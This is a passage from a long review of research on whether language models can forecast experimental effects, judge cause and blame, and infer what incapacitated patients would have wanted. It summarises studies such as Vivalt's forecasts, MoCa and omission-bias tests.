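Astra's squared error was 39% lower than from guessing the average effect and 47% lower than from guessing zero. The improvement looks smaller in absolute error, which averaged 0.098 SD for Astra and 0.122 SD for guessing the average effect. Much of Astra's advantage therefore came from avoiding very large misses.

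The last column corrects for noise in the experiments. If an experiment with few participants reports an effect of 0.15 SD when the true effect is 0.10, a perfect forecast of 0.10 will look wrong. For results with a known standard error (the typical size of this noise), Vivalt subtracts the square of the standard error from the squared forecast error. On those 538 questions, the correction lowered Astra's figure from 0.024 to 0.015, so more than a third of its apparent error was probably noise in the experiments.

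Both simple rules are weak baselines because neither uses any information about the intervention. A better baseline is the average result of earlier studies of the same intervention and outcome, such as the effect of cash transfers on school enrolment. Averages from an older collection of development studies gave a mean squared error of 0.095, but the effects in that collection were larger than the newer ones. When Vivalt rescaled them to match, the error fell to 0.035 and the difference from Astra's was no longer statistically significant. Vivalt didn't ask people to forecast the same effects, so we don't know whether economists who read the plans would have done as well.

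The models also estimated their uncertainty reasonably well. Each gave ranges meant to contain the reported effect 80% of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and for GPT-5.1 they contained it 65% of the time. Errors were generally larger when the ranges were wider, so the models could partly tell which effects would be hard to predict. Astra exaggerated much less than GPT-4 had in the survey experiments. On average, the difference between two reported effects was 86% as large as the difference Astra forecast. The two studies used different experiments, so better models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

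### Could the answers have leaked?

Vivalt searched for earlier disclosures of each paper's results and excluded any paper with one, even a seminar abstract. The models also had to report whether they recalled a result. They reported recalling results from some of the excluded papers but from none of the papers in the sample. This is encouraging, although a model can absorb a result without being able to report remembering it.

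Vivalt also checked for leakage by removing each model's most accurately forecast papers one by one, up to about half the sample, since leaked results should produce suspiciously accurate forecasts for a few papers. The models still beat the average-effect rule on the remaining papers, so leakage would have to be widespread to explain the result.

The plans could contain hints, because some described pilot studies. The plan for an experiment on nursing-home admissions, for example, gave racial differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points from its pilot. Excluding papers with such plans from the May sample left Astra's error at 0.023, against 0.038 for the average effect. But it removed three papers that had supplied 611 of the 862 questions, leaving 251. Vivalt gives each paper equal weight in the main figures, so those three don't dominate the result, but the test is still closer in size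 to 21 experiments than to 862.

The sample may also be unusually easy. It includes only studies with detailed plans, and the models tended to do better when the plans were longer. Researchers usually have some reason to expect that the interventions they test will work, and a long plan explains those reasons. The models' forecasts may therefore rely partly on the researchers' judgment.

With those reservations, this is the strongest evidence so far that language models can usefully judge what interventions do to people. It comes from current models and new results, and recall is unlikely to explain it.

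### Realistic people, wrong effects

Many users of simulated participants have no experiment to compare the results with, so they check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026) show in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that this check can be badly misleading.

For example, suppose that belief in climate change averages 60 out of 100 among people who read no message and 62 among people who read one. A model that predicts 61 for everybody is only a point away from each average, but its predictions imply that the message has no effect. Another model predicts 40 without the message and 42 with it, which is 20 points too low for both groups but gets the effect exactly right.

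Li and Ji used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries received one of 11 climate messages or exercises, or none. It measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was the number of trees people earned by working at a task. Three models simulated each participant from a profile that included age, education, possessions and politics.

Realism was measured by comparing each simulated answer with the real person's answer. The models missed by 24 to 26 points out of 100, barely worse than the 23 to 24 points for simple regressions fitted to real responses to the same questions. But the models' errors on the effects were around 9 points, about twice the regressions' errors of a little over 4. It is understandable that the models did worse, since the regressions had the advantage of learning from those responses. More importantly, the comparison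 of individual answers did not reveal how much worse the models were at predicting effects.

Realism was also a poor basis for choosing a prompt. Showing the models the answers of six similar people made the simulated answers more realistic for all three models, but it made the estimated effects worse in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for the effect on action rose from 8 points to 44. A different prompt, which told the models to work out a person's values, beliefs and sense of obligation first, improved the estimates in eight of the nine combinations, although its results for realism were mixed. Across countries, the correlation between realism and accuracy about effects was only 0.10.

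### Believing and doing

The models made their largest errors when predicting action, and Li and Ji attribute part of the problem to the models linking action too closely to belief. Among the real participants, belief in climate change and work done to plant trees had a correlation of 0.11. In GPT-4o-mini's simulations, the correlation was 0.39 with the ordinary prompt and 0.75 with the prompt about values. The models also seemed not to use the content of the messages properly when they predicted action. When the researchers rewrote messages to argue the opposite case, the predictions for belief and policy support generally moved in the right direction, but those for action followed no consistent pattern.

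Still, the close tie between belief and action can't be the whole explanation. The prompt about values produced the tightest tie, yet its predicted effects were the most accurate overall. When Li and Ji told the model that beliefs and behaviour are only loosely related, its forecasts of action improved for some messages and worsened for others.

A model could learn this mistake from narrative text. A character in a novel who becomes convinced that a factory is poisoning the river will usually do something about it, because the plot depends on it, while most real people who come to believe this do nothing. This is only a guess, since the study didn't examine training data, and plenty of other writing also treats people's opinions as a guide to how they will act.

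This study used GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, all small and old by the standards of late 2026. All the experiments concerned climate change. Stronger models may make smaller errors, as Vivalt's results suggest. But realism still wouldn't be a valid test of effects, because the calculation with 60 and 62 applies to any model.

### When a trial is too small to tell

Batistoni and colleagues found much the same problem in two field trials where official records showed who had been vaccinated. They used GPT-4o and four open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Without data from the trials, the open models' estimates of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points. After further training on related experiments and surveys, the four open models estimated the Swedish payment's effect at 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. The effect in the data reserved for scoring was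 4.7 points.

Training the models on a fifth of the trial's own participants, as a pilot sample, brought their predicted vaccination rates close to the real ones. The models learned who tends to get vaccinated but not how payment changes that, and their estimates of the payment's effect mostly reflected chance variation in the pilot. By chance, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by only 1.6 percentage points among the Swedish pilot participants, and the models trained on that sample alone estimated an effect between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

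The trials were too small to show much either way, although this result seems to contradict Vivalt. Across the five Swedish interventions, the pilot-trained models' typical error was 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 2.3 for a forecast that none would have an effect. Sampling noise alone could produce an error of up to 3.5, so even a model that predicted the true effects exactly could have scored no better than the forecast of no effect. The Ghanaian trial was noisier still because most of the variation was between villages. In a pilot with ten or eleven villages per group, the estimated effect of one cash payment was in the wrong direction.

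The two studies also address different questions. Vivalt's shows that the newest models do better than simple rules on average across many experiments. Someone planning one vaccination campaign needs a good forecast for that campaign, which a good average doesn't guarantee.

### Groups that talk before they decide

People often make decisions together, so a forecast may have to account for what happens when they talk. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three foreign-policy experiments with GPT-4o playing every participant. In one, people choose between a safe and a risky response to an epidemic, with outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. In another, they judge whether a military incident was deliberate, and the number of deaths varies. In the third, they judge a proposal from either an adversary or another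 source. The original participants decided alone, as a group of equals, or as a leader with advisers.

The simulated groups held discussions in which each member could speak or pass. The effect went in the same direction as in the human groups in five of six comparisons. Random guessing would match at least five about 11% of the time, so this is modest evidence. The epidemic problem is also one of the most famous in psychology, and the human results were published in 2022, before GPT-4o existed, so the model's answers could have come from descriptions of these biases in its training data.

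The simulated discussions were also less like human ones than the overall effects suggest. On the incident and the proposal, the simulated members ended up closer to agreement than real members did. A simulated group that agrees too easily may still choose correctly on average, but it would be a poor guide to whether one stubborn adviser could have changed the outcome.

### Forty policies

*Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) comes much closer to a counterfactual by asking models what would have happened without each of 40 policies that economists and other social scientists had already studied. In the best-known example, a group of Israeli daycare centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents came late than would have without the fines, apparently because they now saw lateness as something they could pay for.

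Four models each answered every question 50 times, ten times with each of five prompts. GPT-5.2 was right 96% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.5 80%, Claude Opus 4.6 75% and GPT-4.1 68%. Only 39% of answers were correct on the daycare fines, and 38% on US laws that let people carry concealed guns. The study that He relies on found that these laws increased violent crime, but researchers still dispute this, so some of the "wrong" answers may be defensible.

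He attributes the errors to intuition, since fines should discourage lateness and models have difficulty overriding that expectation. A simpler possible explanation is that models fail to reverse the direction of the effect. The fines increased lateness, so the correct answer about what would have happened without them is "decrease". A model that answers "increase" is marked wrong even if it has learned the actual result. Unlike intuition, this would explain why, on questions about direction, the models did no better on the obvious policies (68%) than on the counter-intuitive ones (69%).

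Telling the models to reason step by step raised their accuracy on these questions from 72% to 93%, which also suggests that the errors are more likely to be slips than false beliefs. The gain was about 27 percentage points for obvious policies but 14 for counter-intuitive ones, so intuition probably causes some of the errors. Whatever the cause, a model that doesn't reverse the direction has failed to apply the premise, which is a failure of counterfactual judgment even if the model has learned the facts.

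The overall scores overstate the models' skill, because 14 of the 40 questions asked only for a yes or no, and the right answer was always "no". The models got 99% of those right and averaged 69% on the other 26. With one prompt, which mentioned that some analysts thought the policy had made no difference, they got only 34% of the 26 right, about what they would get by guessing among the three options.

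The label "counter-intuitive" is also questionable. He assigned it alone, then asked three people with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine to predict the outcomes. Their agreement was weak, at 0.32 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If people disagree about what they expect a policy to do, it is hard to call a result counter-intuitive.

### Do famous results get better answers?

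He also tested whether the models were "causal parrots", repeating causal facts they had read. If they were, they should do better on famous results, such as the paper on daycare fines, which is among the most cited in behavioural economics. But the citation counts of the original studies had no detectable relationship with the models' accuracy.

This is weaker evidence against simple recitation than it seems. He chose all 40 policies because they were prominent enough to be in the training data, so the test compares well-known studies with very well-known ones. A model could have read about all of them often enough to recite the results. With only 40 cases, the test could also easily miss a moderate relationship. And if some errors came from failing to reverse the direction, a model could have recalled a famous result perfectly and still got the answer wrong. Forecasts of unpublished results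 are a much better test of whether a model can do more than recite.

Another way to prevent recitation is to disguise the events. *SocietyBench* (Wang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) uses five real events, including a dispute at a Chinese university library and the escalation of US tariffs. The researchers replaced the names, shifted all the dates by the same amount, and asked six models what would happen next. GPT-5.5 did best, with 75 points out of 100. Answering 50% to everything would earn 50 on the probability questions. Restoring the real names and dates raised scores on those questions by only one point on average. The models may not have been relying on memory, or they may have recognised the events despite the disguise. The researchers had other models try to identify each event first, which makes recognition less likely but doesn't rule it out.

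The paper calls its disguised events "counterfactual social worlds", but they differ from what happened only in names and dates. The models are forecasting how events unfold when nobody changes anything, so a good score doesn't show that they can predict what an intervention would do. They also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever was getting attention would continue in the next few days. News coverage could encourage this error, since reporters seldom write about the weeks when nothing happens.

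### From the average to one person

As with the two brothers and the apology, even a perfect forecast of an average effect doesn't show what would have happened to one person. If Karin got the Swedish offer and had the vaccine, we can't tell from an average effect of 4.2 points whether she would have had it without the offer.

A model could narrow this down if it could predict which kinds of people respond to an intervention, but the evidence that models can do this is poor. Zhu and colleagues tested whether effects varied with personal characteristics, such as whether one kind of person was more sensitive to the wording about lives lost. GPT-4o matched the human result in 91 of 108 combinations of effect and characteristic, but in all 91 neither the people nor the model showed a significant difference. GPT-4o reproduced none of the differences found in real people and produced 11 that were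 absent from the human data.

Models do badly even at the easier task of predicting a particular person's ordinary answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) tested "digital twins", simulated copies of real people built from detailed information about each one. The correlation between the twins' answers and those of their originals averaged about 0.2 across all questions. The detailed information gave no statistically significant gain in accuracy over demographic facts alone. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) also reported that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent.

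Batistoni and colleagues had more success with individuals in Sweden, where the survey had asked people for their views on vaccination. Models trained on the pilot sample reduced the squared error of individual predictions by 15% to 17%, compared with giving everyone in a group the same probability. A simple regression on four of the survey's questions did just as well. Even a correct prediction that someone will get vaccinated doesn't show whether the money caused them to do it.

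### Stories or research papers

None of these studies shows that models learned to forecast from narrative text. Large models are also trained on many research papers, which, unlike novels, report average effects directly. Anyone who has read enough of these papers knows that most interventions do little, that people's opinions are easier to change than their behaviour, and that reminders usually help a bit.

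In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a small version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, a total of 1.3 billion tokens. They then gave it pairs of abstracts from 2023, one real and one in which neuroscientists had altered the result, and counted the version that was less surprising to the model as its choice. The model chose the real abstract 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and did about as well as human neuroscientists.

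A tiny model that had never read a story could predict results as well as experts, at least in this format. The format may favour a model that has learned how such papers are usually written, and larger general models scored about 15 points higher, so the tiny model had not learned everything useful for the task. Neuroscience is also very different from research on job seekers and daycare centres. But social scientists have published thousands of experiments too, so models could also be forecasting their results from patterns in research papers rather than stories.

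Stories could still help a model make these predictions. A study plan describes a new intervention in a particular place, and the model may need a sense of how a tired parent or an anxious job seeker would respond before it can choose the right earlier studies for comparison. To test this, researchers would have to train one model without the social-science literature and another without fiction, history and biography, then have both forecast the same new experiments. Removing the research papers would probably harm forecasts of average effects more than removing the narrative text would. It might do much less harm to judgments about a single family that no experiment has reported on.

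## Judging cause, blame and permissibility

A man leaves a garden gate open, a small child wanders into the road, and a car hits her. Saying that he caused the accident implies that it wouldn't have happened if he had shut the gate. Saying that the driver could have avoided it implies that braking sooner would have saved the child. When we divide responsibility between them, we consider how much difference each could have made.

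A model that gets these counterfactuals wrong is likely to blame the wrong person. But getting them right isn't enough, because two people can agree about everything that would have happened and still disagree about who deserves the blame.

### How close each person came to deciding the outcome

The obvious test of whether an act caused a result is whether the result would have been different without the act. This works when a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, since any of the six could have changed the result by switching sides. But if the candidate wins 11–0, no single voter could have changed the result, so the test implies that nobody caused the victory.

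In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern replace this yes-or-no test with a number. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + *k*), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make their act decisive, or zero if their act wasn't a cause.

In the 6–5 vote, each winning voter is already decisive, so *k* = 0 and each has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 vote, a voter becomes decisive only after five others switch sides and make the count 6–5, so *k* = 5 and each voter has a responsibility of 1/6. These numbers measure how close each voter came to deciding the outcome. They aren't shares of a total, since the six winners in the close vote have 1 each.

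Blame also depends on what people knew. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, and only one rifle has live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the responsibility a person would expect to bear, given what they believed beforehand, so each marksman has a blame of 1/10. A court might care more about what someone should have known, in which case the same calculation can use the beliefs they should have had.

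Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that the measure roughly captures how people allocate responsibility. But it can assign equal responsibility to people whose roles differ. Suppose a medicine cabinet has two locks. Carol has the only key to one, Ann and Bob each have a key to the other, and a patient dies because nobody opens the cabinet. Each of the three gets a responsibility of 1/2, because each needed one other person to act. Yet nobody could have opened the cabinet without Carol, while Ann and Bob could have replaced each other. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) criticizes this result and proposes counting every group that could have changed the outcome, not just the smallest.

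Chockler and Halpern also deliberately left a person's intentions and other options out of the measure. Their example is President Truman, who was clearly responsible in part for the deaths at Hiroshima. To judge whether he acted wrongly, we would also have to consider what else he could have done and what would have happened as a result.

### Why people choose the rule-breaker

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a merry-go-round horse that can hold only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy climbs on too, against the rules, and the horse breaks under their weight. It would have held if either child had stayed off, so each has a responsibility of 1. But when psychologists ask whether Billy caused the horse to break, people tend to say yes.

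One explanation, similar to norm theory's account of regret, is that people can more easily imagine Billy following the rules and staying off the horse than Suzy getting down, so his act stands out as the one that made the difference. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) builds this idea into the formal definition of a cause by taking into account how normal the alternatives are.

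Another explanation is that people call Billy the cause because they want to blame him. This can't explain everything, because people also tend to name unusual events as causes even when those events break no rule.

"Did Billy cause it?" is partly a question about norms, which matters when testing models. A model that answers "No more than Suzy did" has the counterfactuals right but disagrees with most people.

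### What MoCa measured

Nie and colleagues took 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas from 24 psychology papers. They had 25 people answer yes or no to whether someone or something caused the outcome in each story, or whether an act was morally permissible in each dilemma. They counted "yes" as the right answer if more than 60% of people said yes, "no" if fewer than 40% did, and "ambiguous" otherwise.

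GPT-4 did best of the models tested, matching people on 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the moral dilemmas. These scores are poor, given that answering "no" to every causal story would have scored 35% and answering "ambiguous" to every dilemma would have scored 47%. GPT-4 looks better without the ambiguous stories. Given one dilemma where most people approved of the act and one where most didn't, it would have ranked them correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 61% for causal stories.

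To find out why the verdicts differed, the researchers also labelled each story with factors that psychologists think matter, such as whether the harm was avoidable or would have happened anyway. They measured how much inevitability affected a model's verdicts by taking its average probability of answering "permissible" when the harm was inevitable and subtracting its average when the harm was avoidable. They did the same for people and for the other factors.

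People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause if it was abnormal. One version of GPT-3.5 was even more sensitive to abnormality, while several small models weren't sensitive to it. GPT-4, ChatGPT and an early Claude were much more lenient than the other models about inevitable harm. People generally find harm more acceptable as a side effect than as a means to an end, but no model's answers clearly showed this pattern.

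This method is weakened by other differences between the stories. Those with inevitable harm also have different plots, victims and numbers of deaths, and 62 dilemmas are too few for these differences to average out reliably. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024) avoids much of this problem by generating versions of the same scenario that differ in one factor at a time. It compared 100 people with GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, and found that people and models both judged harm more harshly when it was avoidable or served as a means to an end. So MoCa may have underestimated how similar the models were to people, at least in how they judge inevitable harm.

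The remaining differences don't seem to come mainly from misunderstanding the stories. Another version of GPT-3.5, given a few examples, correctly labelled 86% of the causal factors and 71% of the moral ones. As with Mary and the mouldy chips, a model can identify the relevant fact without using it as people would.

### Have the differences shrunk?

*Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (Zhang, Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested slightly newer models on 187 stories from an earlier version of the MoCa collection, this time allowing only "yes" or "no" answers. Six models agreed with the majority of people on 62% to 69% of the stories. The average person did so on 70%, so much of the apparent disagreement between models and people comes from people disagreeing with each other.

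In one of the stories, Janet's job is to oil a machine, and she forgets. Kate, who works in human resources, notices this and knows how to oil it, but does nothing, and the machine breaks. The accepted answer is that Kate's inaction was a cause, but a reader could reasonably disagree, since oiling the machine wasn't her job. Zhang and colleagues point out that the scoring treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous verdict.

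Newer models weren't always closer to people's judgments. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 55% of the time, while the older GPT-4 did so 62% of the time. Reasoning models did badly on a larger set of 1,093 stories, most of which GPT-4o had written by adapting the originals. DeepSeek-R1 scored 57%, while always answering "yes" would have scored 54%. Four people who tried 100 of the stories scored between 60% and 69%.

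R1's score rose to 70% when it had to identify factors such as intention and norm-breaking and then apply a fixed procedure. The researchers had checked that this procedure gave the accepted answer to every generated story when it started from the right factors, so the test can show that models identify the factors fairly well, but not that the procedure describes how people judge new cases.

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent comparison, with 7,639 questions. Some come from controlled stories and others from Reddit posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. In one story, a general tells a platoon leader to shell either of two abandoned buildings. The general doesn't know that there are workers in one of them. The platoon leader does, but chooses that building anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries out the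 order. The model must rate each person's responsibility as high, medium, low or absent, and then rate their blame on the same scale.

Grok 4.3 did best of 32 models, choosing the same level as people 58% of the time. Its rankings of the people within a story had an average correlation of 0.63 with the human rankings. The human answers came from two psychology experts, who agreed on 87% of the questions, and Yu and colleagues dropped the rest. Grok's score is well above the 25% expected from random guessing, but it often disagreed with the experts on questions where both gave the same answer.

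Yu and colleagues also examined five small open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers could read from the models' internal activity whether a person had acted deliberately and whether that person had a duty to prevent the harm. Pushing the activity along the direction for either factor moved the verdicts as psychological theory predicts. Doing the same for whether the person could have prevented the outcome, the most plainly counterfactual of the five factors studied, rarely had the predicted effect. These models may judge blame mostly by intention and duty, or the researchers may not have found the right direction to push.

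A study of teamwork gives clearer evidence that models neglect what people could have done. *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, by Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues, uses 55 scenarios in which two contestants try to lift a box together. Suppose the box needs 6 units of force. One contestant can exert at most 4 units and the other at most 8, but each exerts only 2, so they fail. If the other's effort stayed the same, the weaker contestant would have needed full strength to lift the box, and the stronger one only half.

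In cases like this, people blamed the stronger contestant more. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini blamed both about equally, because their answers mostly followed the force each contestant exerted. People's judgments followed a mixture of how hard each contestant tried and how easily more or less effort would have changed the result. The models' ratings of credit after a success still correlated with people's at 0.79 to 0.90, but their ratings of blame after a failure correlated at −0.11 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.20 for GPT-4o and 0.46 for GPT-4. If the researchers had tested only successes, they could easily have concluded that the models judged as people do.

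Xiang and colleagues suggest that internet text may emphasise results more than effort. But novels contain a great deal about people who tried hard and failed, so a lack of examples may not be the problem. The models may instead have failed to recognise that the alternatives were relevant. All three models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

Models also seem to predict harsher reactions to wrongdoing than people do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026), people expected those who broke a social norm to feel shame about 19% of the time and guilt about 22%. Commercial models gave similar figures, and open models gave higher ones. Models differed more from people in their predictions about onlookers. People sometimes expected onlookers to feel ashamed or guilty too, as a father might when his son behaves badly. The models mostly left this out and predicted that onlookers would condemn and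 intervene.

Larger models generally agree with people more, but these results don't show that models' judgments have steadily converged with people's since 2023. The studies use different scales, and none appears to have repeated MoCa's analysis of factors on the strongest models of late 2026. Oh and Demberg (2025) also found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that models' moral choices can change when the options are labelled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", so some earlier comparisons with people may mostly reflect formatting.

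### Acting and letting things happen

People often judge a harmful act more severely than an equally harmful failure to act, which is called omission bias. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found that models show this bias more strongly than people do. Their first study compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas, some of them about self-interest and the common good. In the moral dilemmas, the models usually favoured doing nothing, and did so more than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, so rewording it could reverse their advice.

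Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without post-training and concluded that post-training probably causes both biases. If so, a model's reluctance to act is weak evidence of what it learned from stories.

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models with 218 pairs of dilemmas. In one pair, you have hit a deer with your car, and it is lying in the road in pain. Your friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend is waiting for you to tell them to do it, and the question is whether you will. In the second, the friend is about to do it, and the question is whether you will stop them. Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer "yes" and then "no", and someone who thinks it should live will answer the reverse. Two "no" answers count as omission bias, and two "yes" answers count as action bias.

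| Model | "No" to both (%) | "Yes" to both (%) | Consistent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 49 | 5 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 11 | 5 | 84 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45 | 2 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | 6 | 9 | 85 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6 | 23 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 0 | 82 |
| Grok 4.3 | 12 | 15 | 73 |

In all three model families that Lee and colleagues compared, the larger model had less omission bias, so the bias seems to shrink with size. But omission bias alone is a misleading measure, since Gemini, for example, rarely gave two "no" answers but often gave two "yes" answers. Asking eight of the models to reason step by step cut their average omission bias from 30% to 14%, but raised their action bias from 6% to 14%.

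The rates would probably be lower in everyday use, because the researchers picked dilemmas on which a model gave conflicting answers when it argued from different moral philosophies. They didn't test people on the same pairs, so the results can't show whether these models are now more or less biased than people are.

Saying "no" twice isn't necessarily a mistake either. You might be unwilling to order the deer's death and also think you have no right to overrule a friend who has decided to end its suffering. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but your relation to the friend's decision is different, and on many moral views that difference can matter.

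### What agreement with people is worth

A model whose judgments match people's can help a lawyer predict how a jury will divide the blame, but it is less reliable for deciding who deserves the blame, because people's verdicts depend on things that most of us think shouldn't count.

The clearest example is outcome bias. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) asked more than 2,000 people to judge a doctor's decision to operate on a man with a heart condition. Some read that 8% of patients die from the operation and that this operation succeeded. Others read that 2% die and that this patient died. People rated the riskier decision higher because it turned out well. It averaged 1.66 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the safer decision averaged 0.88.

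Philosophers call it moral luck when someone's blame depends on chance in this way. According to Nautilus' *How Considering False Histories Changes Our Moral Judgments*, a 2014 study by the psychologist Heather Lench and colleagues found that most people reject moral luck in principle but still let chance affect their judgments in practice. If a model preferred the safer operation, its answer would fit people's principles even though it differed from their verdicts.

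The outcome shouldn't affect the answer about the operation, because the story states the risk and the question is about the quality of the decision. The verdicts are still understandable, since outcomes do matter in other judgments. When we don't know how risky a decision was, a bad outcome is some evidence that it was careless. The law also punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even if the only difference is that one gun jammed.

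Few studies directly compare people and current models on moral luck. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) describes related work by Matsuura and colleagues, who found that models judged clinical histories differently depending on the outcome, much as people do with hindsight. Models can evidently pick up such habits, but this doesn't show whether the habits are stronger or weaker in models than in people.

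People tend to blame a driverless car more than a human driver for identical harm, and *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A test that rewards agreement with human judgments would count this bias as a success.

In other cases, the model differs from people and is right. Suppose a lawn is wet, and either rain or a sprinkler could be the cause. Learning that it rained should make the sprinkler a less likely explanation. Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, gave people and four models problems with this structure, where probability theory determines how the answers should change. GPT-4o and Claude made this kind of adjustment, and Claude came closer than people did to treating the two causes as independent. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) found that step-by-step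 reasoning can bring models' answers to such problems closer to people's, up to a correlation of about 0.85, but this isn't an improvement where people are wrong.

It would also be a fault for models to match the self-serving way people assign credit and blame. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) had pairs play a game in which each round could end in a harvest or a capture. Human players in the safer position claimed 47% of the credit for a harvest but accepted only 30% of the blame for a capture. Models in that position took nearly equal shares of credit and blame. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the models chose the midpoint of the scale in 74% of rounds and may have been avoiding a commitment.

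Models' moral judgments can also differ from people's for the worse. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), inducing an emotion in a model reversed up to 20% of its moral verdicts, with smaller effects in more capable models. People showed no such systematic shift. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) make the general point in their title, *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*.

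The philosopher Knobe, in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across Both Demographic Groups and Situations*, concludes from two decades of data that people's philosophical intuitions are mostly quite stable. Some early experiments had found that people judged a dilemma differently depending on which other dilemma they had read first. A stable verdict can still be wrong, since outcome bias is stable too. When the participants in *Twin-2K-500* judged the doctor again in a later round, the averages were 1.64 and 1.04.

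Human judgment may also be a better guide to what we can fairly expect of someone than to what was possible. In *LLM-Generated Possibilities Shape Moral Judgments*, Kirfel, Engelmann and Nussberger note that people usually consider only a few default options when they ask what someone could have done, while language models produce a broader range. The broader range could help an investigator prevent the next accident. But a model could also unfairly blame a driver for missing an option that nobody would have thought of in half a second, even if that option would have prevented the accident.

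Pairs of stories partly solve the problem, because they can expose a bias without assuming that the majority is right. We could give a model two stories about the same operation, with the same risk but different outcomes, and see whether its rating of the decision changes. We would still have to decide ourselves which differences ought to matter, which is easy enough for the operation but much harder for the deer.

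## Judging what a person would have wanted

A man has had a severe stroke. He can't speak, and he needs a machine to breathe. His doctors doubt he will recover. He left no instructions, so they ask his wife whether he would want to stay on the machine.

In many countries, someone deciding for a patient who can't decide is supposed to make the decision he would have made, even if she wants something else or thinks something else would be better for him. This rule is called substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides it into a counterfactual question, what the patient would decide if he were in this situation and able to decide, and a moral claim, that the right choice is whichever one matches the answer. A counterfactual is only one of the things we weigh when we assign blame, but here it settles what to do for anyone who accepts the moral claim.

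### How accurate relatives are

Patients who can no longer communicate can't confirm whether someone else has judged their wishes correctly, so researchers test people who can. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies in which patients read about hypothetical illnesses and said which treatments they would want. Their surrogates, the people who would decide for them, separately predicted their answers. According to *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, the studies covered 2,595 patient-surrogate pairs and 151 scenarios, more than 90% of which involved treatment needed to save or sustain life. The surrogates were right 68% of the time.

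Surrogates whom the patient had chosen were no more accurate than others, and it isn't clear that talking with the patient beforehand helps. *I Wish I Knew* reports that earlier conversations may not make surrogates significantly more accurate. But *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists a 1994 study that linked such conversations with a 29% increase in accuracy.

A percentage like this can also overstate how well surrogates judge. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* (2013), 200 pairs considered whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment. Surrogates were right 96% of the time, but 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always answered "yes" would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who refused it. To judge how impressive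 68% is, we would need to know how much the patients in those 16 studies agreed with one another.

### A model trained on one person's words

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed a statistical predictor. It would use a survey of many people's circumstances and treatment preferences to infer a patient's preferences from facts such as age and religion. Critics objected that this would treat the patient as a member of a group. In response, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more personal version, a language model further trained on text by or about the patient, such as emails, health records and interviews.

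A model that learned what one man would have wanted largely from his own account of his life would be using narrative text unusually directly. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) imagine such a model finding an email from 1990 in which a patient called John tells a friend how sad he is that the friend's father can't communicate after a stroke, and says he would never want to be kept alive like that. The forgotten email could help John's family even if they ignored the model's conclusion.

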